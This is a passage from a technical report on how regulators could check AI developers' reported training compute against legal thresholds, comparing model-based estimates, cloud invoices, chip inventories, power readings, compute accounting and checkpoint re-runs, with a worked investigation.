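An authority that knows the bias can divide it out, which restores the original figures. Correcting for a bias is harder if the authority only suspects one. Suppose it thinks its estimates may be anywhere from correct to three times too high, and to be safe it triples the estimate it requires to flag a model. If there was no bias, its chance of detecting a model at ten times the threshold falls to 56, 22 or 14 percent.

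Overconfidence has a similar effect. If a range that should contain the truth 90 percent of the time contains it only 70 percent of the time, the false-alarm rate at the threshold is 15 percent instead of 5, whatever the width of the range.

### Do these checks catch only gross underreporting?

When estimates have an error factor of 3, model-property checks catch underreporting nearly every time only if the developer reports about a tenth or less of its true compute. In Europe, the chance of a flag is still 35 percent for a developer that reports a third of its true compute and 65 percent for one that reports a fifth. A company that wanted to be confident of escaping detection would have to keep its underreporting small, so the checks may deter somewhat more underreporting than they reliably detect.

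A checker who has the weights and a credible token count can do much better. Epoch AI sees "little room for error" when model size and dataset size are both known. If the checker can establish the token count to within a factor of 1.3, the chance of detection reaches 95 percent when actual compute is 1.7 times the threshold, or 2.2 times the reported figure once the Commission's margin is included. The checker would nearly always detect a developer that reported less than half its compute.

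But a dishonest developer would lie about the token count. The weights fix the parameter count, so the developer can report a tenth of the 6ND total only by claiming a tenth of the tokens. The token count is credible only if the checker can confirm it from something other than the developer's statement.

Without such confirmation, the checker can still use the range of 10 to 50 trillion tokens that other developers' disclosures suggest. The table shows how well that would work for two models whose true figures are public. It assumes that the developers had reported only a tenth of the true figures, and that the checker used 22 trillion tokens and an error factor of 3.

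| | Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| True compute | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Report of a tenth | 3.8 × 10^24 | 7.1 × 10^23 |
| Tokens the developer would have to claim | 1.6 trillion | 3.6 trillion |
| Bar for a flag, with the margin | 1.5 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Checker's estimate | 5.3 × 10^25 | 4.3 × 10^24 |

The estimate is over the bar in both cases. If the developers had instead reported a third of their actual training compute, the bar would be three and a third times as high. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B would still be just over it, but the estimate for Qwen3-32B would be well under, because Alibaba used more tokens than the checker assumed.

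Checks based on other kinds of evidence often miss even gross underreporting. With an error factor of 10, which is typical of estimates from an API, a check misses a tenfold gap half the time. With a factor of 31, it misses the same gap about 70 percent of the time. The Commission's margin raises both rates slightly.

Estimates from capabilities may be an exception for non-reasoning models from about the same period as the reference models. Epoch AI tested its benchmark method on such models by leaving out ones with known compute, and found that the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. With an error factor of about 5, a check would have a 95 percent chance of detecting a model trained with 25 times the threshold, and a 76 percent chance at ten times the threshold. Epoch AI declined to apply the method to reasoning models such as o1,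 and it didn't apply it to Gemini 2.0 Pro because that model came out later than the others. Most frontier models of 2026 would be excluded on both grounds.

A check can also miss a large gap because the compute leaves no trace in what the checker examines. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training was 90 to 99 percent of total training compute, according to an analysis of compute-based policies by Epoch AI. An estimate that counted only pre-training would have been at most about 10 percent too low. Developers now also put substantial compute into synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

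Suppose half of a model's countable compute went into those stages, and the checker estimated only the other half. A model at ten times the threshold would then look like one at five times. With an error factor of 3, detection would fall from 96 to 78 percent, and with a factor of 10, from 50 to 31 percent. If the hidden stages took nine tenths of the compute, the model would look like one exactly at the threshold and would have a 5 percent chance of being flagged, the same as for an honest developer. Nine tenths would be an extreme share today, but an outsider can't rule it out from the weights.

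The check fails if the developer never shows anyone the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates two tasks: verifying that declared uses of AI chips are what the developer says they are, and verifying that there are no undeclared uses. A check on a finished model can help only with the first. If a company trains a model at 100 times the threshold and uses it only internally, the large excess does not make the check any more likely to detect the violation.

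### Would a looser rule be enough?

A 5 percent false-alarm rate may seem too cautious for an authority that only wants to decide whom to question. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that thresholds should be used to identify potentially risky models for notification and further scrutiny, such as evaluations and risk assessments. If a flag leads only to a request for documents, the authority could arguably flag every model whose estimate is above the threshold.

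That rule would catch more underreporting. A model at twice the threshold would have an 85, 69 or 63 percent chance of being flagged, depending on the error factor, instead of 27, 13 or 9 percent. But a developer exactly at the threshold would have a 50 percent chance, and many honest developers below it would also have a substantial chance. With an error factor of 31, the chance is 37 percent for a model at half the threshold and 14 percent for one at a tenth of it.

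The total cost depends on how many models are below the threshold. In 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP. Subtracting the 33 over the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP leaves about 290. The next table compares these 290, assumed to be spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with the 25 over-threshold models for which Epoch AI had figures.

| Error factor | Strict rule: over the threshold and flagged, of 25 | Strict rule: false alarms, of 290 | Loose rule: over the threshold and flagged, of 25 | Loose rule: false alarms, of 290 |
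|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 1 | 21 | 17 |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 18 | 35 |
| 31 | 4 | 3 | 17 | 52 |

The false-alarm counts are probably too high, because small models tend to outnumber large ones and an even spread puts too many models close to the threshold. If the only models at risk were the 22 that Epoch AI could not rule out, and all of them were at half the threshold, the loose rule would produce about 3, 7 or 8 false alarms. Bias would raise the counts. With an error factor of 3 and estimates three times too high, the 17 false alarms in the table would become about 70.

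The table also makes the loose rule look more useful than it would be. Most of the 25 developers over the threshold would presumably notify the Commission as the law requires, so a flag helps only when it catches one that didn't. Suppose two developers fail to notify, each at three times the threshold, and the error factor is 10. The loose rule would be expected to flag 1.6 of them and 35 honest developers, so about one flag in 23 would be correct. The strict rule would be expected to flag 0.4 of them and two honest developers, so about one flag in six would be correct.

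Epoch AI's test of its benchmark method includes examples of both kinds of error. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, and 2.0 × 10^25 for the middle of three Llama 3 models, when the true figure was 6.3 × 10^24. A loose rule would have flagged both models, although both were under the European threshold. The strict rule, with a bar of 5 × 10^25 for an error factor of 5, would have flagged neither. But it would also have missed the largest Llama 3 model, which was over the threshold at 3.8 × 10^25. Epoch AI estimated that model at 2.6 × 10^25 in one test and 4.6 × 10^25 in another.

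So the objection is partly right. With an error factor of 3 and little bias, the loose rule catches nearly twice as many models, and a few unnecessary letters may be acceptable. With wider ranges, it mostly adds honest developers to the list. An authority could choose a rule in between. If it accepted a 20 percent chance of flagging a developer at the threshold, then with an error factor of 10 it would flag estimates above 3.2 times the threshold, and detection at ten times the threshold would rise from 50 to 79 percent.

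How loose the rule can be also depends on what the regulator does with a flag. The EU's AI Office can respond by asking the provider for its records. California's Attorney General enforces the state's law through civil suits, and a rule whose flags are wrong 22 times in 23 gives a poor basis for suing.

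## What billing, chip inventory and power records show

Bills, chip inventories and power records let a checker estimate training compute without guessing the number of parameters or tokens. If a record covers only one training run, the estimate can be accurate to within about 30 percent. But most records cover a whole building or company, and at the largest developers one run is a very small part of the total.

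### From chips to operations

The hardware formula is

C = chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed is the number of operations per second a chip could perform if it never had to wait. Chips wait for data from memory and from each other, so a run uses only part of their peak speed. Epoch AI puts this share, called utilization, typically at 30 to 50 percent in large distributed runs. Utilization figures usually count only the operations the model needs, so they leave out recomputation.

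Nvidia's H100, the most common chip in Epoch AI's data on notable models, can perform up to 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second (989 teraFLOP/s) in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 percent utilization, one H100 performs about 1.42 × 10^18 operations in an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours at that rate, equivalent to 32,500 chips running for 90 days.

Epoch AI estimates the power such a cluster draws with a second formula:

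power = chips × power per chip × server overhead × cooling overhead

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Nvidia's standard server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, of which the chips account for 5.6, so the server overhead is a factor of 1.82. Epoch AI uses a factor of 1.08 for cooling and other losses in the building in 2025, based on Google's figures. Multiplying these three numbers gives about 1,376 watts per chip, or about 45 megawatts for 32,500 chips.

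| | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chip-hours | 7 million | 70 million |
| Chips, for a 90-day run | 3,250 | 32,500 |
| Power | 4.5 megawatts | 45 megawatts |
| Electricity over the run | 10 gigawatt-hours | 97 gigawatt-hours |
| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | $14 million | $140 million |

The price is the least stable number in the table. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts one-year H100 rentals at about $3 an hour in 2023 and in the low $2s during 2024. For Anthropic's 2024 bills, it assumes $1.50 to $2.50 per H100-equivalent hour. At those prices, a run of 10^26 operations would cost $105 million to $176 million. A checker who can see the developer's contract should use the contract price.

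DeepSeek-V3 is a useful test of the hardware formula because DeepSeek published both the chip time and the model's details. It reported 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed but slower links between chips. It also reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which give 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At peak speed, the chips would have performed 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, so utilization was about 33 percent. A checker who knew only the chip-hours and assumed 40 percent utilization would have estimated 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about 20 percent too high but within the European Commission's margin.

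Both figures come from DeepSeek, so the test shows only that they are consistent with each other, but it can still expose some false reports. If DeepSeek had reported the true token count but only a tenth of the chip-hours, the implied utilization would have been 330 percent, which is impossible. If it had reported the true chip-hours but only a tenth of the tokens, the implied utilization would have been 3.3 percent, and DeepSeek would have had to explain why it was so low.

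Knowing which number format a developer used doesn't help a checker much unless the checker also knows what utilization developers achieve with it. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, in which these chips have a peak speed of 1,979 teraFLOP per second. It achieved only 17 percent of that peak. A checker who knew the format and assumed 40 percent would have estimated 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, 2.4 times too high.

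### Invoices

A cloud invoice is the most direct record, since it usually lists the chip type and the number of chip-hours. If all the chip-hours went into one run, the main unknown is utilization. The logarithmic midpoint of the 30 to 50 percent utilization range is about 39 percent, and each end is a factor of 1.3 away, the same size as the Commission's margin. If the checker also doesn't know the number format, the true compute could be up to twice the estimate.

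Company accounts show only the amount spent, so the price per chip-hour is also unknown. With prices between $1.50 and $2.50, the combined error is typically a factor of about 1.4. Suppose a developer spent $100 million on a run. The middle assumptions of $2 and 40 percent utilization give 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but the extremes give 4.3 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26, so spending alone can't show whether the run crossed the American threshold.

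A regulator could check a developer's cloud invoices against the supplier's copies. This is possible for OpenAI and Anthropic because, according to Epoch AI, cloud partners own virtually all of the capacity they use. There are also few suppliers to check with. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI typically get capacity from their parent companies, so at best they have an internal transfer record, with both copies under the same management.

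Invoices also show the time a customer paid for, which may exceed the time used. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its capacity on long-term contracts, and a customer with reserved chips normally pays for them even when they are idle. An invoice therefore gives an upper limit on the compute used, but doesn't identify the jobs. A developer might use the same 70 million chip-hours for one large training run, a thousand experiments, or answering customers' questions.

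A single invoice can also cover only part of a run. In the earlier example, the developer could use one provider for the 7 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and another for the 4 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. At $2 per chip-hour, the bills would be about $98 million and $56 million, and neither alone would suggest a model over 10^26 FLOP. Splitting or altering work to avoid regulation is known as compute structuring. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist) proposes a way to detect it, using realistic assumptions about what cloud providers can observe. Detection is harder for a provider that sees only one stage, and a regulator would need both providers' records.

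### Chip inventories

A chip inventory shows how many chips a developer has, but not how long they ran or what they were used for. It is most useful for showing what a developer could not have done. A company with 3,000 H100s and no access to other chips would need 975 days to train a model with 10^26 FLOP at 40 percent of the 16-bit peak. Even at 50 percent of the 8-bit peak, it would need more than a year.

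Checking chip inventory works only if the inventory is complete, and the developer itself owns the smaller part of it. A checker also has to count rented chips, chips that belong to a parent company, and chips in other countries, and exclude chips the company has bought but not switched on. Epoch AI assumes that chips come into use between one and a half and six months after Nvidia records their sale.

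Developers also use many kinds of chip, so the checker has to convert them to a common unit. Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent, which is based on peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as 2.53 H100s and Amazon's Trainium2 as about 0.66. Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. These equal 470,000 H100s, so counting each chip as one H100 would overstate the site's capacity by about half.

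The owner of the chips can count them almost exactly, but outsiders have to estimate the number. Epoch AI made two estimates for OpenAI. The first uses the 1.9 gigawatts of capacity that OpenAI disclosed for the end of 2025 and the mix of chips that Nvidia sold. It gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range from 1.25 to 2.19 million. The second uses OpenAI's reported cloud spending and gives 1.64 million, with a range from 1.14 to 2.41 million. The two methods agree well for 2025 but less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 and the power method 384,000.

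The evidence conflicts more for Anthropic. Anthropic reportedly spent about 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, but OpenAI estimated in a memo to its investors that Anthropic had about three-quarters as much power capacity as OpenAI. Epoch AI suggests several explanations. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, paid less for its chips, or used less efficient ones. The companies may also have counted differently, and OpenAI had a reason to skew its estimate of a competitor.

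The estimate for Google DeepMind is even wider, from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, this is because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between the laboratory, cloud customers and its other products. The size of a company's fleet also depends on which chips are counted. A careful analyst could include or leave out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which may amount to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet.

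### Power meters and satellite images

Electricity readings show when chips were working, which a chip inventory can't. The site's operator has these readings, and so does the site's utility, unless the site generates its own power. To convert energy use into operations, a checker divides it by the power per chip to get chip-hours, then applies the hardware formula.

Suppose a site full of H100s used 100 gigawatt-hours for a training run. At 1,376 watts per chip, that is about 73 million chip-hours, or just over 10^26 FLOP. The position of the meter can introduce error, because a meter at the edge of the site includes cooling and one at the server racks doesn't. The factor for cooling and other losses may also be far from 1.08. Epoch AI uses a range of 1.1 to 1.7 for the data centers that OpenAI uses. It also adds about 14 percent for computing equipment outside the servers, with a range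 of 0 to 35 percent. Combining these ranges with the uncertainty in utilization gives a typical error of about a factor of 1.4. Chips that draw less than their rated maximum during training would increase the error.

The type of chip makes a larger difference. Including the extra equipment, Epoch AI puts an H100 at 1,453 watts and a GB200 at 2,090 watts, but the GB200 does 2.53 times as much work. The same electricity therefore supports about 1.8 times as many operations on GB200s. At those rates, a 10^26 run would draw about 51 megawatts on H100s and 29 on GB200s. A checker who knows the power draw but not the type of chip could easily misjudge the size of a run.

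Satellite images are weaker evidence. An analyst can estimate the most power a site could use from the size of its buildings and the number of cooling units, but the images don't show how much power it used over three months. It is reasonable to assume that the capacity estimate could be off by a factor of two either way, though this isn't a measured error rate. A site that appears to have 45 megawatts could then power anywhere from about 16,000 to 65,000 H100s. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to their main methods. But anyone can buy the images, and they may reveal an undeclared data center.

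Power readings might also show which job the chips were doing, because training tends to make thousands of chips work and pause together, while requests from users arrive irregularly. Scher and Thiergart expect that classifying work from power use would be difficult if a state were trying to cheat, but think it could be feasible, especially if the verifier gets temporary access to the code and can record the power pattern of each kind of work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports progress on a narrower problem, finding that a verifier can distinguish training from declared inference (running a finished model for users) and from idle time by the current an individual chip draws. The method compares the readings with reference recordings, so its results depend on how complete and trustworthy those recordings are. It also needs a sensor at the chip, and a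 utility's meter for the whole site gives much less detail.

The errors in this table apply when the record covers one run and nothing else.

| Record | Typical error in compute | Who holds it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice with chip-hours | Factor of 1.3; up to 2 more if the number format is unknown | Developer and cloud provider | Idle time, other suppliers, which job ran |
| Spending total | Factor of 1.4, plus number format | Developer, its auditors and investors | The same, and the type of chip |
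| Chip inventory | Factor of 1.3 if the running time is known; otherwise only an upper limit | Owner of the chips | Running time, idle time, rented chips, which job ran |
| Power meter | Factor of 1.4; up to 1.8 more if the type of chip is unknown | Site operator and utility | Number format, other sites, usually which job ran |
| Satellite images | At least a factor of 2 for capacity | Anyone who buys them | Running time, type of chip, tenants, which job ran |

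### One run in a very large fleet

These errors are much smaller than those of most estimates made from an API or from benchmarks. But they apply to a single run only if someone has already separated that run from the company's other work, and at a large developer that separation is most of the difficulty.

Anthropic's bill for computing and related infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If all of it went on H100-equivalents at $2 per chip-hour, it would buy nearly 5 billion chip-hours. At 40 percent of the 16-bit peak, those chips could perform about 7 × 10^27 operations. That is enough for about 70 training runs at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP or 700 at the European threshold of 10^25, but the company could also have spent the same amount without any single run reaching either threshold.

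OpenAI's fleet gives a similar result. Over 90 days, 1.74 million H100-equivalents supply 3.8 billion chip-hours, and a 10^26 run would use 1.9 percent of them. The 90 percent range for the fleet's size is 940,000 H100-equivalents wide, which is equal to about 29 clusters of the size needed for a 10^26 run.

An outsider could estimate the largest run's compute by assuming it used a certain share of the fleet's total, but would have little to base that share on. For Anthropic's third quarter, a 5 percent share gives about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP and a 20 percent share gives 1.4 × 10^27, and neither share is absurd. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP implies that a typical model's share is lower than both.

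Capacity evidence was much more informative a few years ago. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. At that year's chip rental price of about $3 an hour, a 10^26 run would have taken nearly half of that, and an investor reading the accounts would almost certainly have noticed. Since then, the company's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, while the threshold has not changed. OpenAI's compute spending is growing similarly, and its president testified that it would reach $50 billion in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*.

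Total spending can still show that a small company stayed under the threshold. Suppose a developer's H100 bills for the whole period come to $30 million. Even at $1.50 per chip-hour and 50 percent of the 8-bit peak, that pays for only 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so no model it trained on those chips can be over 10^26. The authority would want to confirm that the company had no free computing credits and no newer, cheaper chips, but it wouldn't need to examine individual jobs.

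### Compute accounting

With a large fleet, a verifier has to account for the jobs themselves, starting from the data center's register of what its chips did. If T is the total number of chip-hours available and L is the number the verifier has confirmed as legitimate work, a hidden run that needs V chip-hours is impossible when

T − L < V

Suppose a data center has 40,000 H100s, which provide 86.4 million chip-hours in 90 days. The operator shows that 60 million went into serving users and 20 million into declared training and experiments, which leaves 6.4 million. A 10^26 run at 40 percent utilization needs 70 million, so the operator appears to have had far too few chip-hours left for an undeclared run of that size. The remainder is only slightly less than the 7 million needed for a 10^25 run, as given in the table above.

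But a cheat may have used its chips efficiently, so the verifier should calculate V from the best performance it considers plausible. At 50 percent of the 8-bit peak, a 10^26 run needs only 28 million chip-hours and a 10^25 run 2.8 million. The data center's 6.4 million unexplained chip-hours are still too few for a hidden 10^26 run, but they are enough for two 10^25 runs, so a hidden run of that size has not been ruled out.

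At a company with 5 billion chip-hours a quarter, ruling out a hidden 10^26 run on the same assumptions would require that less than 0.6 percent of those hours be unexplained. For a 10^25 run, the limit would be 0.06 percent. Idle chips alone could exceed both limits many times over, since every operator has spare machines, machines under repair and new racks that have not started work. The operator would have to prove that those chips were idle. Power readings are good evidence, because an idle chip draws much less power than one in training.

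The total T also needs its own evidence. If the register covers every chip in one building but the company rents another that it never declared, the accounts can balance even though they omit the run. Scher and Thiergart favor tracking chips from the factory onward over searching for secret data centers, partly because few companies make advanced chips and partly because developers can spread training across several sites.

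### Re-running logged work

A register is of little use unless the verifier can test its entries. One way to test them is to repeat a sample of the training. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights, during training. The verifier picks a random interval between two consecutive checkpoints, trains from the first using the same code and data, and compares the result with the second. The two won't match exactly, because chips don't always add numbers in the same order, so the verifier has to allow a small difference.

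If a fraction f of the logged chip-hours is false and the verifier repeats n segments, chosen in proportion to their chip-hours, the chance of picking at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a tenth of the log is false, repeating 30 segments gives a 96 percent chance of catching at least one false segment. If 1.4 percent is false, which is enough to cover a 10^26 run in Anthropic's quarter, repeating 30 gives only a 34 percent chance, and reaching 95 percent takes 213. That could still be affordable. If each segment took 1,000 chip-hours, repeating 213 would cost about $430,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

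The formula assumes that a false entry fails when the verifier repeats it, but a developer could get a false entry past this check by logging real work and overstating how long it took. A job that needed 10 million chip-hours could appear in the register as 11 million, with the other million going to a hidden run. The repeated segment would still produce the right weights, so to catch the padding the verifier has to know how fast the job should have run on that cluster. If it can predict this only to within 10 percent, the developer can pad every job by almost 10 percent, which at Anthropic's scale would free enough chip-hours for several runs of 10^26.

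In Baker and colleagues' scheme, the verifier checks that the declared work is reproducible and that its total computing matches what power meters or other sensors recorded. They say one unsolved research problem is how to estimate the best achievable utilization for a given job and cluster. They also want tests for code and data that a developer has designed to fool a partial re-run.

Partial re-running is more useful against a developer that admits to a run but understates its size. Repeating a segment shows how many parameters the model uses and how many tokens it processes in each training step. Multiplying the tokens per step by the number of steps between the first and last checkpoints gives the total token count, which can't be read from the finished weights. The developer could still withhold some checkpoints, but the weights would then change more between two saved checkpoints than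 the logged training could produce.

In a treaty between rival states, the verifier would need a data center that both sides trust with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one attempt to reduce the trust required, using several independent re-computations, cross-checks and physical monitoring. David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, writes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that these tools aren't ready to deploy. A domestic regulator has an easier job because it can send auditors to the company's own premises, question the engineers and punish false statements. Scher and Thiergart expect that this kind of access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet.

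### An audit proposal with a 6 percent error

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed that AI companies publish regular, audited reports on how they use their compute. Auditors would verify that the compute they can see follows the claimed allocation, and that the company is not hiding other uses from them (Lifland, 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*).

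*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a procedure for reporting how a company uses its compute. The company logs every job in a database, with its chip-hours, owner, type of chip, time window, and code and data or token counts. It converts the chip-hours to a common unit, sorts the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable, and estimates idle time. It then publishes the shares of compute, perhaps every two weeks, with short descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as not advancing capabilities. An outside auditor verifies the result.

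In an illustrative disclosure, research and development on capabilities takes 64 percent of compute, serving customers 19 percent, idle chips 7 percent, and safeguards and other work the remaining 10 percent. Such disclosure is meant to let companies slow AI development by moving compute out of capabilities work, and to let others confirm that they have done so.

Dean and Larsen think the basic procedure would fail against a company with a strong incentive to cheat. They argue that with further measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent even then. That figure is an estimate that hasn't been measured, and in the blog version they say they aren't very confident in any given detail. They worry most that a company would use outside compute or misclassify capabilities work, partly because it could drift into either without anyone plainly lying.

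An error of 6 percent would be small enough for the proposal's own purpose. If a company promised to cut capabilities work from 64 to 20 percent of its compute, the error couldn't hide a failure to do so. But it is large compared with a single training run. If it means 6 percent of the company's total compute, it would come to about 300 million chip-hours in Anthropic's third quarter, or 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP at 40 percent of the 16-bit peak. That is enough for four runs at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, or more than 40 at the European threshold of 10^25. The error would be smaller than one run at the American threshold only if the company spent less than about $2.3 billion over the same period, and smaller than one at the European threshold only if it spent less than about $230 million.

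Even an error-free disclosure wouldn't show whether a training run exceeded the compute threshold. The disclosure covers how a company classifies its compute, and the capabilities category includes thousands of experiments as well as any frontier training run. A company could truthfully report 64 percent for that category whether its largest run took 5 × 10^25 FLOP or 10^27.

Hiding a training run would be harder than the 6 percent figure makes it look, because the run's 70 million chip-hours would usually be concentrated on tens of thousands of closely connected chips for weeks. The run would also produce checkpoints and need a team to keep it going. An auditor who examined each of the largest and longest jobs might find it quickly, even if the fleet's totals were off by several percent. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation are harder to find this way, because a developer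 can divide them among many smaller jobs that look like ordinary inference.

The database behind the disclosure would therefore be more useful to an authority enforcing a threshold than the published percentages. It lists the jobs, how long each took and which other jobs each one started. But under the proposed format, inference and monitoring jobs are the only ones for which it records the model used. For research and development jobs, which include training, it records the code and datasets but not the model. To total the compute behind one model, an auditor would have to work out which pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and data-generation jobs contributed to it. If the company also logged the model that each job helped to produce, the auditor could start by adding up the rows for that model.

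## Combining the evidence in an investigation

A checker who can examine both the model and the company's records has to decide what to look at first, how much weight to give each result, and when to stop. It usually makes sense to start with whatever is cheap and unintrusive. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest this for tracing exported chips: remote checks run all the time, and inspectors visit only high-risk sites or places where something looks wrong. For training compute, the same reasoning gives five steps:

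1. Test the developer's report for internal consistency.
2. Run the model-property checks.
3. Request records of chip-hours.
4. Compare those records with the chip inventory and power readings.
5. Re-run samples of the training or inspect the site, but only if a gap remains.

The order can change. If a small company's total spending on chips rules out a large run, an authority that can get that figure should ask for it first.

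An invented case shows how the steps work. A developer tells an American authority that its model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, below the threshold of 10^26. State law doesn't require this figure, but the developer offers it to explain why it filed nothing. It says the model has 400 billion active parameters and was trained on 25 trillion tokens using 42 million H100 chip-hours.

### From the report to the records

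The 6ND formula and 42 million chip-hours at 40 percent utilization both give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer's numbers are consistent. That doesn't close the case, because all the numbers come from the developer. If they had been inconsistent, the authority should have first asked which operations the developer counted. A good explanation could have closed the case, provided the corrected total was well under the threshold. Without one, the authority would have had grounds to request records immediately.

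Next, the checker tests the model through its API and estimates 3 × 10^26 FLOP, with a 90 percent range of a factor of ten either way. The developer's figure falls within that range, which runs from 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^27. The estimate is also well below the 10^27 needed for a flag if the authority accepts only a 5 percent chance of flagging an honest developer. This result justifies asking for records but not accusing the developer. An estimate below 10^25 could have closed the case, because the whole range would have been under the threshold.

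Avellar and Grunewald describe an audit, designed for export rules, that would suit the third step. The cloud provider collects its allocation logs and bills for each customer, converts the chip-hours to FLOP, adds up the customer's jobs, and checks the sum against the total hours billed. The authority should get these records from the provider, not through the developer. In this case the records show 84 million chip-hours for the model, twice what the developer declared. At 40 percent utilization, that is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If the records had shown about 42 million, and nothing had pointed to a second provider, the authority could have stopped there.

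The developer's figure could still be right if the chips were idle half the time or ran at only 20 percent utilization. Inventory and power readings test the first explanation. The billed hours equal about 39,000 H100s running for 90 days, which would use about 116 gigawatt-hours if the chips were working. A much lower meter reading would mean the bill overstated the work, and the case might close in the developer's favor. Here the site has 40,000 chips and the meter reading is close to 116 gigawatt-hours, so the chips were busy. The estimate from the records is still 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, with a standard deviation of 0.1 orders of magnitude that comes mostly from uncertainty about utilization.

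### Weighing the two estimates

The standard way to combine independent estimates is to weight each by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its standard deviation. Because the errors are factors, the checker averages the logarithms:

combined log = (w₁ × log₁ + w₂ × log₂) / (w₁ + w₂)

| | Estimate | Base-10 logarithm | Standard deviation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model check | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 26.48 | 0.61 | 2.7 |
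| Records | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 26.08 | 0.10 | 100 |
| Combined | 1.23 × 10^26 FLOP | 26.09 | 0.099 | 102.7 |

The average excludes the developer's own figure because that is the claim under test. The model check changes the average very little because it has less than 3 percent of the weight, even though its estimate is two and a half times the estimate from the records.

The estimate from the records is three standard deviations above the developer's figure. If that figure were true, an estimate this high would occur only about 0.1 percent of the time. The estimate from the model check is 1.15 standard deviations above the figure, which would happen about one time in eight. Almost all the evidence for underreporting therefore comes from the records. The case would be weaker in Europe, because the Commission's margin allows a true total of up to 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP for this report, and the estimate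 from the records is only 1.9 standard deviations above that.

It is less certain that the model crossed the threshold. The combined estimate is 0.09 orders of magnitude, or 0.91 standard deviations, above 10^26, which gives a probability of about 82 percent that the model crossed it. An authority could therefore be nearly sure that the report is wrong, but if it concluded that the model crossed the threshold, it would still have almost a one in five chance of being mistaken.

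The 82 percent probability assumes that, before seeing the evidence, the authority considered every order of magnitude equally likely. Large models are rarer than small ones, so this assumption makes the probability too high. If each order of magnitude contained a tenth as many models as the one below it, the probability would fall to 75 percent. The model check depends on this assumption far more than the records do. Under the original assumption, the records alone give a 79 percent chance that the model is over the threshold, and the model check alone gives 78 percent. With the rarer large models, those figures fall to 71 percent for the records and 27 percent for the model check.

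### When to re-run or inspect

Although 82 percent would seem to be enough for American civil courts, which usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, the figure depends on an assumed utilization, and the developer could answer with a measured one. At peak speed, 84 million chip-hours would give 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP, so the model crossed the threshold only if utilization was above about 33 percent, which is almost exactly DeepSeek-V3's utilization.

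The authority should therefore find out how fast the training ran. Its verifier can take a saved checkpoint, repeat a short stretch of training on the same kind of cluster, and time it. Suppose this measures utilization with a standard deviation of 0.03 orders of magnitude, or about 7 percent.

| Measured utilization | Training compute | Chance of being over 10^26 | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
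| 20% | 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP | Under 1% | The developer was right, and the case closes |
| 33% | 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP | About 42% | The threshold question stays open |
| 38% | 1.14 × 10^26 FLOP | About 97% | The authority has a strong case |

A short test leaves out time lost to crashes and restarts, so the verifier would need the log of interruptions. It would also need to know whether the measured utilization includes recomputation. If the 38 percent included a full repeat of the forward pass, the total without that repeat would be about 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Whether the model was over the threshold would then depend on whether the authority reads the statute as counting recomputation.

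Repeating the whole run would be expensive and wouldn't give a clear answer. As *SciCheck* (2026) explains, two honest runs that start from different random numbers end with different, equally valid weights, so there is no single correct result to compare with. Rerunning a short segment from a saved checkpoint makes comparison easier, but the allowed difference must be large enough for honest runs to pass and small enough for false ones to fail.

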